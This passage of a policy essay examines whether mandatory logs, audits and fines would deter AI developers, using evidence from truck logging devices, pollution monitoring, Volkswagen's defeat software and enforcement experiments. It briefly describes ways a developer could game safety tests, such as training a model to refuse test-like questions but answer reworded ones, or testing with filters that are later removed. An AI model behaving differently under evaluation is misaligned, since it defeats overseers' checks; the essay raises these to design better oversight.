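a = m/(1 + k) + w/(1 − k²)

b = m/(1 + k) − kw/(1 − k²).

Without a logging rule, w is zero and the company puts equal effort into both jobs. With the rule, each extra unit of logged effort reduces unlogged effort by k units. If m is 3 and k is 0.5, a rule that raises w to 1.5 increases logged effort from 2 to 4 and reduces unlogged effort from 2 to 1.

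If a unit of unlogged work removes r times as much risk as a unit of logged work, the rule makes the public less safe whenever k × r is greater than 1. In the example, that happens if r is above 2. For a company that can easily hire more testers, k is close to zero because the company gives up little unlogged work. It can be negative if, for instance, software built for the biological test also helps staff find hacking risks, so that a rule covering one job improves both.

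Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer can't measure an important task, it may do better to offer only a weak reward for the tasks it can measure. This is an argument against heavy fines, because a larger fine for an unfinished biological test strengthens the incentive to finish it and so draws more staff away from the search for hacking risks.

### Reasons not to look

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described a second cause in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that checks on its own staff deters some violations, but it also produces evidence of the rest. If the company is liable for whatever its checks reveal, it may prefer not to check.

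Suppose a company's employees commit ten violations a year and the authorities discover each with a probability of 10%, so the company expects one fine a year. An internal monitoring programme would reduce the violations to six, but it would also create records and witnesses that would raise the chance of discovery to 30%. The company would then expect 1.8 fines a year, so even a free programme would leave it worse off. The programme would add $800,000 a year to its expected penalties if each fine were $1 million, and $8 million if each were $10 million. A heavier fine therefore gives the company more reason not to monitor.

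The state can correct this by setting a lower fine for violations that a company finds and reports itself. In the example, the programme reduces the company's expected penalties if that fine is below about 56% of the ordinary fine. The state can also require the checks and penalise a company that doesn't carry them out.

An AI developer might decline to run an evaluation because a court or regulator could later obtain the result and use it to show that the developer knew of a danger. If it never tests how well its model helps to design a virus, it may be able to say truthfully that it knew of no such danger. California's SB 53 excuses a false statement only if it was both honest and reasonable, so a court might reject that defence. But the developer could avoid the issue by saying nothing about a risk that no rule requires it to test for. Mandatory logs make it harder to skip tests that the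 rules name, but they could discourage staff from looking for new dangers, where a developer's own curiosity matters most. Lawyers may also advise staff to discuss doubts by telephone rather than in writing.

American air monitoring provides some evidence that organisations avoid collecting unfavourable data about themselves. Local agencies run many of the monitors that the federal Environmental Protection Agency uses to judge their air quality. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors shut down more often on days when local governments had forecast bad air and warned the public. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Some of these shutdowns may have innocent causes, since a heatwave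 can worsen the air and break equipment.

### The truck logging mandate

The closest precedent for compulsory AI logs is an American rule requiring electronic logs in trucks. To prevent crashes caused by tiredness, federal law limits truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working window. Many drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all of them have had to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which records driving time automatically from the engine.

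In 2015, the U.S. Department of Transportation predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It also expected a net benefit of more than $1 billion a year, mostly from reduced paperwork. The mandate could therefore have been worth its cost even if it didn't make the roads safer.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested the prediction about safety. According to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, they used four million roadside inspections and every crash carriers had to report to the federal government between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers compared a control group of eight of these companies with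 smaller carriers, most of which had waited until the law required the devices. Anything that affected all trucks, such as bad weather, should affect both groups.

The mandate clearly reduced the violations it was designed to reveal. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, published in MHL News, reports that serious violations of the hours rules, such as falsifying a log, fell by about 36% soon after the mandate began. After April 2018, when the government began to enforce it strictly, they were down by more than 50%. Among independent drivers with a single truck, the share of inspections that found such a violation fell from 10.6% to 8.0% and then to 6.0%. It levelled off there, probably because inspections are so infrequent that some drivers still expect to escape detection.

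Other violations increased, mainly among the carriers that the mandate affected most. The table compares weekly averages for roughly the first eight months of 2017 and of 2018.

| Carrier | Unsafe-driving violations | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent drivers with one truck | Up 43.4% | Up 11.6% |
| Carriers with two to six trucks | Up 18.6% | Up by roughly as much |
| Large carriers | Up 6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

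The researchers' explanation is that most of these drivers are paid for what they deliver, so a strict limit on hours reduces their income unless they drive faster. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour, has to average 60 to cover them in the legal 11. Unsafe driving also seems to cause more fatal truck crashes than tiredness does. In the earlier model, r may have been well above 1.

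The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on hours. The researchers conclude only that small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have risen. They accounted for changes in the amount of freight and the number of carriers, but their data end nine months after the mandate began, so they couldn't tell whether drivers later adapted.

The rise in recorded unsafe driving could also partly reflect better enforcement. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which enforces the mandate, said in *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023) that inspectors now spend less time reading logs and can focus on other safety problems. They may therefore have caught more speeding even if people drove no differently. But if that were the whole explanation, recorded violations should have risen about as much at large carriers as at small ones.

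A critic quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* accepted the findings on crashes but pointed out that speeding violations had fallen across the industry since the mandate. He attributed the fall to tracking systems that carriers often buy with the logging device and that report a truck's speed to the office. Both accounts can be right, because independent drivers have no office monitoring their speed. If so, the mandate reduced speeding among drivers whose speed was also monitored and may have increased it among the rest.

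Later figures are inconclusive. FMCSA reports that the share of inspections that found a driver over the time limits fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% in December 2021. It doesn't say how many crashes the mandate prevented, and explains that new hours rules, exemptions during the pandemic and a new drug-testing database make the mandate's effect on safety hard to isolate. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*, a news report on the FMCSA document. Without a figure from before the mandate, it is hard to tell what caused the rise.

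Frontier developers resemble the large carriers more than they resemble independent drivers. The study can't show how large carriers reacted to the devices, because those carriers had installed them before the data began. But large carriers did find it easier than independent drivers to comply with the hours rules. Many keep spare trailers at their customers' warehouses, so their drivers can swap an empty trailer for a full one, while independent drivers have to wait for their trucks to be loaded. A developer with plenty of testers and computing power could likewise finish its tests without delaying a release, and would have less reason to cut corners elsewhere.

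### Falsified electronic logs

Some carriers responded to the mandate by falsifying the new logs. In November 2026, FMCSA took 133 devices off its list of approved models, the most it had ever removed at once. The manufacturers had certified these devices themselves. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) describes providers that allegedly let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the trucks were moving. Some of their logs showed trucks travelling at 130 miles an hour, so the same distance seemed to take less time.

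*The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) cites researchers who think that dozens of registered electronic logging devices may run on the same software platforms, so a carrier could replace a banned device with one that has the same flaws. *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that carriers cited for tampering crash considerably more often than others. Tampering may not cause those crashes, because a carrier willing to falsify its logs probably also neglects its brakes.

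If the provider had to file the latest root of a hash chain with FMCSA every hour, the chain would expose a support line that erased the previous day's driving records, but not a device that recorded false hours from the start. An AI company that writes its own logging software could also record false entries from the start, which is a reason to let an outsider inspect the software as well as the entries.

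### Monitoring on a known schedule

A company may also behave well only when it is being watched. The best evidence comes from air pollution. To save money, the EPA let hundreds of American sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, and it published the dates a year in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare the air over 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013.

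Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Pollution has no natural six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is almost certainly the cause. Consistent with this, there was no gap around sites that measured the air every day, and when a site closed, the gap around it disappeared. The gap exceeded 7% where the previous month's pollution had been above the annual legal standard, and it was close to zero where the air had recently been clean.

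The EPA penalises counties rather than individual factories, so Zou looked for signs that local governments were involved. When local governments expect bad air, they can issue a public warning and ask people to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue a warning on monitored days.

Zou's results are weaker evidence against monitoring than they first appear. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it had taken measurements and barely changed on other days. Counties had therefore been cutting pollution on monitored days without moving it to unmonitored ones. The monitoring did slightly more good than harm, but it made the air look cleaner than it was. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

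Truck inspections have a similar weakness. Liang, an economist at Peking University, found that a truck's accident rate jumps right after a roadside inspection, which adds up to 1,803 extra accidents a year. Inspectors rarely stop the same truck again soon, so drivers speed more and spend less on maintenance just after they pass an inspection. Liang estimates that less predictable inspections would prevent some of these accidents. An AI company that has just passed its yearly audit in Illinois may become less careful for the same reason, whereas an automatic log keeps recording all year.

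In a 2017 study of oil pollution at sea, the Dutch economist Ben Vollaard found that ships illegally discharged more oil after sunset, when authorities find it harder to prove which ship was responsible. Even if an aircraft's radar still finds the oil at night, a conviction is less likely. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be to move a risky project to a team whose computers the log doesn't cover.

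### Software that recognised a test

Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that turned the pollution controls fully on during emissions tests and turned them down on the road. American regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and the software recognised them from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. When researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen models in ordinary traffic with portable instruments on board, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

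A log of the laboratory tests would have been complete and accurate. Similarly, an AI developer could run its biological test with every safety filter switched on, then sell the model to some customers without the filters. It could also train the model to refuse questions like those in the test but answer slightly different ones. In both cases, the log would accurately record a good result. An inspector could check for this with an equivalent of the road tests, by opening an account as an ordinary customer, asking the released model the same questions in different words, and comparing the answers with the logged ones.

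### Costs that nobody could check

Ecuador's tax returns may show the most complete displacement on record. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied what happened after the country's tax authority compared companies' reported revenue with information from their customers and other third parties. The authority wrote to companies whose figures didn't match and asked them to correct their returns.

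The companies that amended their returns reported more revenue, and when the letter stated how much the authority had found, they tended to report exactly that amount. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A company that reported another $100,000 of revenue therefore added only about $4,000 of taxable profit. At a tax rate of 25%, it would pay about $1,000 more in tax instead of $25,000.

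Some of those costs may have been real, since a company that hides a sale may also hide what it spent on it, but this is unlikely to explain nearly all of them. The authority could verify revenue much more easily than costs, so the companies reported more revenue and offset it by claiming higher costs.

An AI company could do much the same with a log of test results and staff judgements. If an outsider can verify that the model answered 30% of the dangerous questions correctly, the company will report 30%. It can then write that the questions were unrealistic, or that its filters would stop any misuse, and approve the release anyway.

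### China's automated monitors

The strongest evidence against this view comes from China, where better monitoring exposed misconduct that was already hidden. Local officials there used to report their own air pollution, and their careers depended partly on the figures. From 2012, the central government installed monitors that sent it readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, a 2022 paper by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, makes 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation, using the different days on which cities switched.

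Reported levels of PM10, the particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% as soon as the equipment changed and stayed higher. The air itself is unlikely to have become that much dirtier in a day, so the earlier reports had probably left out about a quarter of the pollution (0.35 divided by 1.35 is 26%). Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves less because of the false figures.

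If an AI logging regime worked equally well, recorded incidents would probably rise in its first year. A regulator or newspaper might conclude that companies had become less safe, when they simply could no longer hide incidents they were already having.

In *Informed Enforcement* (2024), Sebastian Axbard and Zichen Deng studied whether local officials act on accurate pollution readings. The central government had used fixed criteria to set the number of monitors in each city, so they could compare places where the number differed for reasons unrelated to how hard officials were already trying. They found that monitors led officials to take more enforcement action against nearby companies and to target it better. Overall pollution fell, so the companies had not simply moved it out of the monitors' range. The effect came from officials whose promotion depended on results, and it was larger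 where they had less opportunity to manipulate the data. Some cities still found ways to influence the readings, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* links lower readings to contracts that cities gave to the firms running their monitors.

### When displacement is large

Much of the difference between these cases comes from how broadly the regulator measured. China's monitors measured pollution in the air people breathe, which rises no matter which chimney the smoke comes from. The devices in American trucks measured only driving hours, one of many causes of crashes. Most entries in the proposed AI logs are similarly narrow, since they record that a test took place rather than how dangerous the model is.

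A narrow measure does little damage if offenders have no easy alternative, which may be why studies of hot-spots policing found little displacement of street crime. In Ecuador, taxpayers could enter a larger number in another box on the tax return. Hiding a large training run would be difficult for a frontier developer, but choosing easier test questions takes very little effort. A developer could also train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below SB 53's threshold, and lose little capability.

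Commercial pressure determines how hard a company looks for such alternatives. The truck mandate did not change drivers' pay, so drivers still needed to cover as many miles. Likewise, a company under a logging rule would still face a competitor about to release a similar model. If the company has to finish the biological test before Monday, it may take time from work that the rule doesn't mention. Requiring three more weeks before any release would reduce that pressure, but it would also delay safe models.

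A regulator could measure displacement in AI directly, as Zou did when he used satellites to check the official monitors. It would keep a second set of tests secret and run them on each model after its release. If a company's results on the logged tests improve from one model to the next while its results on the secret tests stay the same or get worse, the company has probably shifted its safety work to whatever the log records.

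## Do inspections and fines reduce pollution and injuries?

The truck mandate and China's pollution monitors changed the chance of detection for whole industries or cities. In most enforcement, an inspector visits one factory or a regulator fines one company. Economists have studied these inspections and fines for decades, mainly in pollution control and workplace safety. Their results help show whether real companies respond to detection, to penalties, or only to the combination.

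### Why simple comparisons mislead

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), testimony to the US Congress, describes three problems with measuring the effect of inspections. Regulators tend to inspect the companies they trust least, which can make inspections look harmful even when they work. Agencies also often send inspectors after a serious accident, which can make inspections look more effective than they are, because a factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without a visit. Finally, inspectors often make a company keep fuller records, so its recorded injuries can rise while its real ones fall. After the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping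 in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

*Effects of inspections on plants' regulatory and environmental performance*, a study of energy-intensive Norwegian factories, found that plants with a higher chance of inspection broke fewer rules but emitted more pollution. Inspections may have failed to reduce emissions, or inspectors may have focused more on the largest polluters.

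Researchers can reduce these problems by tracking each company over time and controlling for what prompted each inspection. Studying a regulator that chooses at random which companies to inspect works better, but few regulators do this.

### What the reviews of environmental enforcement conclude

Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed the evidence on pollution, most of it American. They concluded that inspections and penalties substantially deter both the company they target (specific deterrence) and other companies (general deterrence). They also concluded that these measures significantly reduce emissions as well as violations, so the improvement isn't limited to paperwork.

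These conclusions are firmer than those of the Campbell review of corporate crime, whose averages were mostly too imprecise to show an effect. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), an earlier review for the EPA, gives some of the numbers behind them. Inspections of 77 American pulp and paper mills led to cuts of up to 20% in one kind of water pollution in the following quarter. In Canada, inspections and the threat of them cut the same kind of pollution by about 28%. In one Chinese city, the reduction was only 0.4% to 1.2%. Inspections and enforcement also reduced discharges from 40 government-owned sewage treatment works in Kansas, even though these have no shareholders to lose money.

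The effect of inspections can also fade over time. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found that OSHA inspections reduced injuries by about 19% in 1979–1985, 11% in 1987–1991 and only 1% in 1992–1998. Inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries significantly more than those that didn't.

Few of these studies used random assignment, and Shimshack warns that different statistical methods can give different answers from the same data. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a later survey by Alm and Shimshack, still concludes that traditional enforcement has important deterrent effects, but adds that deterrence can't explain everything companies do about pollution.

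### One fine and the other mills in the state

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) provides the most striking evidence on general deterrence. It covers 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit that limited how much pollution it could discharge into rivers, and it had to measure its discharges and report them every month. Over those nine years, regulators carried out 2,132 inspections and recorded 423 violations, but imposed only 24 fines. They also took 44 formal steps short of a fine, such as issuing notices of non-compliance.

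Shimshack and Ward estimated how likely each mill was to exceed its limits in a given month, depending on what the regulator had recently done to that mill and to others in the same state. They allowed for the mill's size, past pollution and product type, and for differences between states and years. Inspectors visited likely offenders more often, so inspections were associated with more violations in the raw data. To correct for this, they used the inspection rate at other mills in the state, which reflects how busy the inspectors were rather than any suspicion of this mill.

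After one fine, the chance of a violation fell across the whole state by about 64% in the first year and about 27% in the second. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbours, and the difference was not statistically significant. Formal notices without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations by much less than an extra fine, and its effect had largely disappeared after a year.

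Most of the benefit comes from the effect on neighbours. Suppose a state has 20 mills and each violates its permit in 2% of months. Together they commit about five violations a year, so a 64% reduction prevents about three. A researcher who looked only at the fined mill would expect it to average about a quarter of a violation a year without the fine, and would conclude that the fine prevented less than a fifth of a violation.

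The mills reported their own discharges, so the regulator learned of violations even in months without an inspection. But it imposed only about one fine for every 18 violations, so a mill could reasonably expect to go unpunished. When the regulator fined one mill, the others in the state learned that it was prepared to punish violations it already knew about. This suggests that where detection is already likely, raising the chance of a penalty can strongly deter violations, although research on street crime has found no such effect for the chance of conviction.

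The size of the fine mattered less than whether there was one. Fines averaged $48,000, and a fine 1% larger reduced violations by only 0.11% more, so doubling the fine would reduce violations by about 7%. Another study in Shimshack's review found that 8,411 producers of hazardous waste became only about 15% less likely to commit a violation when maximum penalties rose 10- to 20-fold.

A $48,000 fine seems surprisingly small to have influenced a large paper mill. Mills may have taken the fine as a warning of bad publicity or larger fines to come. Compliance may also have been inexpensive, since Shimshack and Ward attribute most violations to choices about maintenance, production and attentiveness rather than to sudden breakdowns. The same fine would probably influence an AI developer less, because finishing a biological test may delay a release by three weeks, while a mill can maintain a filter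 without closing for that long.

The result also has statistical weaknesses. It rests on 24 fines, and the eight authorities that imposed them chose when to do so. A state that has just become stricter may fine one mill and also put pressure on the others in ways that don't appear in the data. If regulators fine mills after an unusually bad spell, some of the later improvement would have happened anyway. Mills might also have responded to a fine by reporting less pollution instead of discharging less. Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector present and found no sign of such underreporting.

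Shimshack and Ward found in *Enforcement and over-compliance* that many plants already within their limits reduced their discharges further when regulators fined another plant. One possible reason is that discharges vary from month to month, so a plant that fears a fine leaves itself a wider margin. An AI developer might do the same by making its tests harder than its safety framework requires, but only if it thought a regulator could tell a hard test from an easy one.

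### Random audits in Norway

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of regulators choosing whom to inspect. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes what Telle calls the first such experiment in environmental enforcement under normal working conditions. In 2007, Norway's environmental agency began checking about 2,000 companies that imported toys, electronics and other goods from Asia that might contain hazardous substances. The agency had hardly enforced the rules on these substances before, so it knew little about which companies to suspect. It grouped the companies by type, size and potential harm, then chose companies at random within each group.

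Some companies received a letter announcing that the agency would audit more importers. Some had to audit themselves by filling in a form, while an official visited others and filled in the same form. The agency also picked many of the audited companies at random for another audit the next year. By the end of 2010, 114 visits and 420 self-audits were complete.

The visits found at least one violation at 54% of companies, while the self-audits revealed one at 30%. Companies were randomly assigned to a visit or a self-audit, so the two groups should have had similar numbers of violations. The self-audits therefore missed more than two in five of the offending companies. Some companies may have lied, and others may not have known the rules well enough to recognise a violation. The paper mills' reports were perhaps more reliable because they contained measurements rather than a company's answers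 about its own compliance. An AI log contains both kinds of entry, such as the number of tasks a model completed and a manager's statement that the test was adequate.

Audits appeared to improve later conduct. Audits found violations at 26% of companies that the agency had audited the year before and at 41% of those it had not. An earlier visit reduced the share with violations by 28 percentage points, and an earlier self-audit reduced it by 12 points. However, most of the later audits were self-audits, so part of the apparent improvement could come from companies learning what to write on the form.

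The letter had no detectable effect. Auditors found violations at 41% of the companies that received it and 33% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for year and type of company reduced the estimated increase to 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest deterrent effect. The threat was also mild. With about 2,000 companies and 50 visits a year, each company's annual chance of a visit was around 2.5%, and the letter didn't state the odds.

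Telle's preferred explanation is that the agency usually began with a warning. A company that expected one could ignore the rules until an official found out, comply by the deadline, and pay no fine. More audits would then give it no reason to comply in advance. Another violation after a warning would be riskier, which could explain why audited companies improved, though the audit may also have taught them the rules. Either way, the result suggests a drawback of the persuasion-first approach that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. If every company can count on a warning before a penalty, the agency does little to deter those it hasn't yet warned.

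### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

Extra detection also achieved little in Gujarat, India, for a different reason. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a regulator there whose strict pollution standards were breached by many factories. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random too. These factories complied only slightly more.

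Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the extra inspectors went to the wrong factories. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. When it chose, the regulator inspected half of the factories less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a mathematical model based on the experiment, they estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the model's assumptions about how the regulator chooses and how factories respond.

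Factories in both groups continued to receive the regulator's ordinary inspections, so the experiment measured the effect of additional visits. It doesn't show what would happen if inspections stopped. But the regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Logs could similarly help an agency with three specialists decide which AI companies to visit. The agency would probably gain much less if it used the logs only to send more people to companies chosen at random.

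### Random safety inspections in California

Random inspections worked better in Californian workplaces. From 1996 to 2006, the state's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected companies in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar companies in the same industry and region. The study counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, because an inspection doesn't change how companies record those claims.

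Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and their cost fell by 26%. Some evidence suggested that the decline lasted at least five years. Levine very roughly estimates that one inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings over that time. The inspected companies were no more likely to close, and their employment and payroll did not fall detectably, but the estimate for sales was imprecise, ranging from a loss of 8.4% to a gain of 8.8%.

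The Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, rated this evidence as moderate rather than the strongest kind. Levine and colleagues didn't have the list Cal/OSHA had randomly selected companies from, so they constructed their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip randomly selected companies. The inspected and comparison groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

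The same three researchers addressed this objection in a 2023 study of a federal OSHA programme that chose workplaces to inspect at random from a known list. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. This fits the finding from Gujarat that choosing the right places matters.

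Like the averages in the Campbell review, neither study separates the effect of fearing a penalty from the effect of an inspector's help. They also leave out any effect on uninspected companies. If the threat of inspection made those companies safer too, the comparison would understate the total benefit.

### Publishing the violation

In 2009, OSHA began issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a threshold of around $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared workplaces just above the threshold with those just below it, which had committed much the same violations but were not publicised. Other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of a publicised one then had 73% fewer violations when inspected, and fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release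 did.

This is strong evidence that publicity can deter, because chance largely determines whether a penalty is $39,000 or $41,000. It doesn't show that publicity works without a penalty, since every press release announced one. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to keep workers from leaving or demanding higher pay after reading that their workplace was dangerous.

Shimshack describes a survey of 233 American companies that also suggests news of enforcement spreads. Of the managers who replied, 89% could remember a penalty against another company, and 63% said they had taken some environmental action after hearing of one. They often remembered the violation but not how much the company had paid. The researchers concluded that such news reminds managers more than it frightens them. Managers may overstate how responsibly they react, so the 63% is probably too high.

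Customers can respond to publicity as well. When Chile banned the sale of fresh hake for a month to protect the species, Andrés González-Lira and Mushfiq Mobarak randomly varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited fish sellers, and sent undercover shoppers to see who still sold the fish. Frequent visits on a predictable schedule worked less well because sellers learned how to get around them. A campaign to inform consumers was almost as cost-effective as the inspections.

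Publicity would probably add less to a penalty against a frontier developer, because newspapers would report the case anyway. It could matter more for a chain of clinics or a regional bank whose misuse of AI would otherwise go unnoticed. Among developers, publicity would matter most for the incident reports that California now keeps confidential. Staff at these companies can easily find other work, and some would mind learning that their employer had hidden an incident.

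### Detection, penalties or both

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Setting | What changed | What happened | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| American paper mills | Penalty: one fine in the state | About 64% fewer violations statewide the next year | Moderate: not random, 24 fines, self-reported pollution |
| American paper mills | Detection: an extra inspection | A small, short-lived fall in violations | Moderate: statistical correction for targeting |
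| American paper mills | Formal notice without a fine | No detectable effect | Moderate: 44 cases |
| American hazardous waste producers | Penalty: maximum raised 10- to 20-fold | About 15% lower chance of violation | Weak: comparison before and after a rule change |
| Norwegian importers | Detection: letter announcing more audits | No detectable effect | Random, but imprecise |
| Norwegian importers | Detection: an audit the year before | Share with violations 26% instead of 41% | Random, but later conduct mostly self-reported |
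| Factories in Gujarat | Detection: inspections doubled, extra visits random | Slightly better compliance | Strong: random |
| Californian workplaces | Detection, with possible penalties: one inspection | 9.4% fewer injuries | Fairly strong: random selection, matched comparison group |
| American workplaces | Publicity: press release about a penalty | 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces nearby | Strong: fixed threshold |

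Companies clearly respond to an inspection of their own premises, at least when it is the first for some time. There is much weaker evidence that a higher chance of inspection deters companies that have not been inspected. The largest effects on other companies followed a fine or a press release about a fine. These results suggest that detection must carry a consequence to deter companies, though the consequence can be fairly small.

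None of these studies varied detection and penalties separately in the same trial, so their effects can only be compared across different industries, countries and decades. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, no earlier study of regulatory compliance had formally compared the effects of certainty and severity of punishment. Laboratory experiments, unlike most research on actual crime, tend to find that severity matters more than certainty.

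### What these industries have that AI lacks

A paper mill's permit states how much it may discharge, and instruments measure whether it stays within that limit. Regulators and mills can argue about whether the limit is sensible, but they rarely disagree about what it is. Nobody can measure the danger from an AI model in the same way. A fine for a late test might well lead other developers to test on time, but that wouldn't mean their models had become safer.

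The Californian study also measured harm using data from outside the inspected companies' safety records. Injuries in dangerous industries are common enough that researchers could detect a 9.4% reduction among 818 companies. A disaster caused by AI may happen once or never, so researchers would have to study smaller incidents or skipped tests, many of which the AI companies would report themselves.

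There are also far fewer frontier developers than paper mills, which makes an effect harder to detect. If a regulator audited five of ten developers at random, the share with a violation would have to differ by almost 60 percentage points between the two groups before researchers could confidently rule out chance. In Norway, the share fell by only 15 points, from 41% to 26%. Testing each developer many times would help, but ten companies that watch one another and use similar methods provide less information than hundreds of separate ones.

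Regulators had also visited the mills about once a year for many years, so managers knew what an inspector would look for and what usually happened next. AI companies have no such history with auditors. An Illinois audit in 2028 may deter them more than a routine visit would, or they may wait to see whether it has consequences.

Most of these differences are smaller for deployers. A regulator could run an experiment like Norway's among employers that use screening software. It could audit companies at random and include a second group that faces an immediate fine instead of a warning.

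The mills' reaction to one another's fines may be the most relevant finding for frontier developers, since a developer would certainly hear about a penalty against a rival. But the mills had 24 fines to learn from in nine years, while a regulator of frontier AI might bring only one or two cases in that time. If the regulator lost its first case, the other developers would also learn from the loss.

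## Does competition between AI companies cancel the deterrent?

Some people in AI expect that whichever company first builds a sufficiently capable system will win nearly everything. A company that believes this may accept any penalty it is likely to face in order to be first. A paper mill that buys a pollution filter, by contrast, loses some profit but doesn't lose the whole paper market to a competitor.

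Suppose the company with the Monday release thinks winning would be worth $10 trillion, and that waiting three weeks would lower its chance of winning by 1 percentage point. Releasing on Monday is then worth $100 billion to it, about 10,000 times the $9.6 million that a week's head start was worth in the earlier calculation for a single company. The maximum European fine of $1.5 billion would hardly matter. Even a penalty that took all $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet would deter the company only if the chance of receiving it was at least 77%.

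The result depends heavily on the assumption that releasing three weeks earlier raises the company's chance of winning by 1 percentage point, and nobody can measure the real figure. If the increase were 0.001 percentage points, the early release would be worth $100 million, and a 7% chance of the European fine would be enough to outweigh it.

Fear of a disaster may not restrain such a company either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would hit every competitor equally does not affect any competitor's decision, however severe the catastrophe. Roughly, a company that expects its rival to release an equally dangerous system faces the same disaster whether or not it waits. A fine does affect the decision, because only the company that cut corners pays it.

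*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in no one's interest, partly because when one competitor rushes, the others become more likely to rush too. If so, a company's reason to hurry depends partly on what it believes about its rivals, and checks on those rivals could weaken that reason.

### A game between two companies

Two companies each decide whether to be careful or cut corners. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both cut corners, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and both run a higher risk of disaster. A company that cuts corners alone gets 4, and its careful rival gets 0. Any company that cuts corners also pays the expected penalty, pS. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's.

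| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − pS |
| Company cuts corners | 4 − pS, 0 | 2 − pS, 2 − pS |

Without a penalty, a company gains 1 by cutting corners if its rival is careful (4 instead of 3) and 2 if its rival is careless (2 instead of 0). Whatever its rival does, a company therefore does better by cutting corners if the expected penalty is below 1, and by being careful if the expected penalty is above 2. If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2, each company does best to copy the other, so both being careful and both being careless are stable outcomes.

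In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company believes. If a company thinks its rival is careful with probability x, care brings it 3x on average, and cutting corners brings it

(4 − pS)x + (2 − pS)(1 − x) = 2x + 2 − pS.

Care is therefore better when x is greater than 2 − pS. The company has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will also take care if the expected penalty, pS, is 1.2, but only more than 20% sure if it is 1.8.

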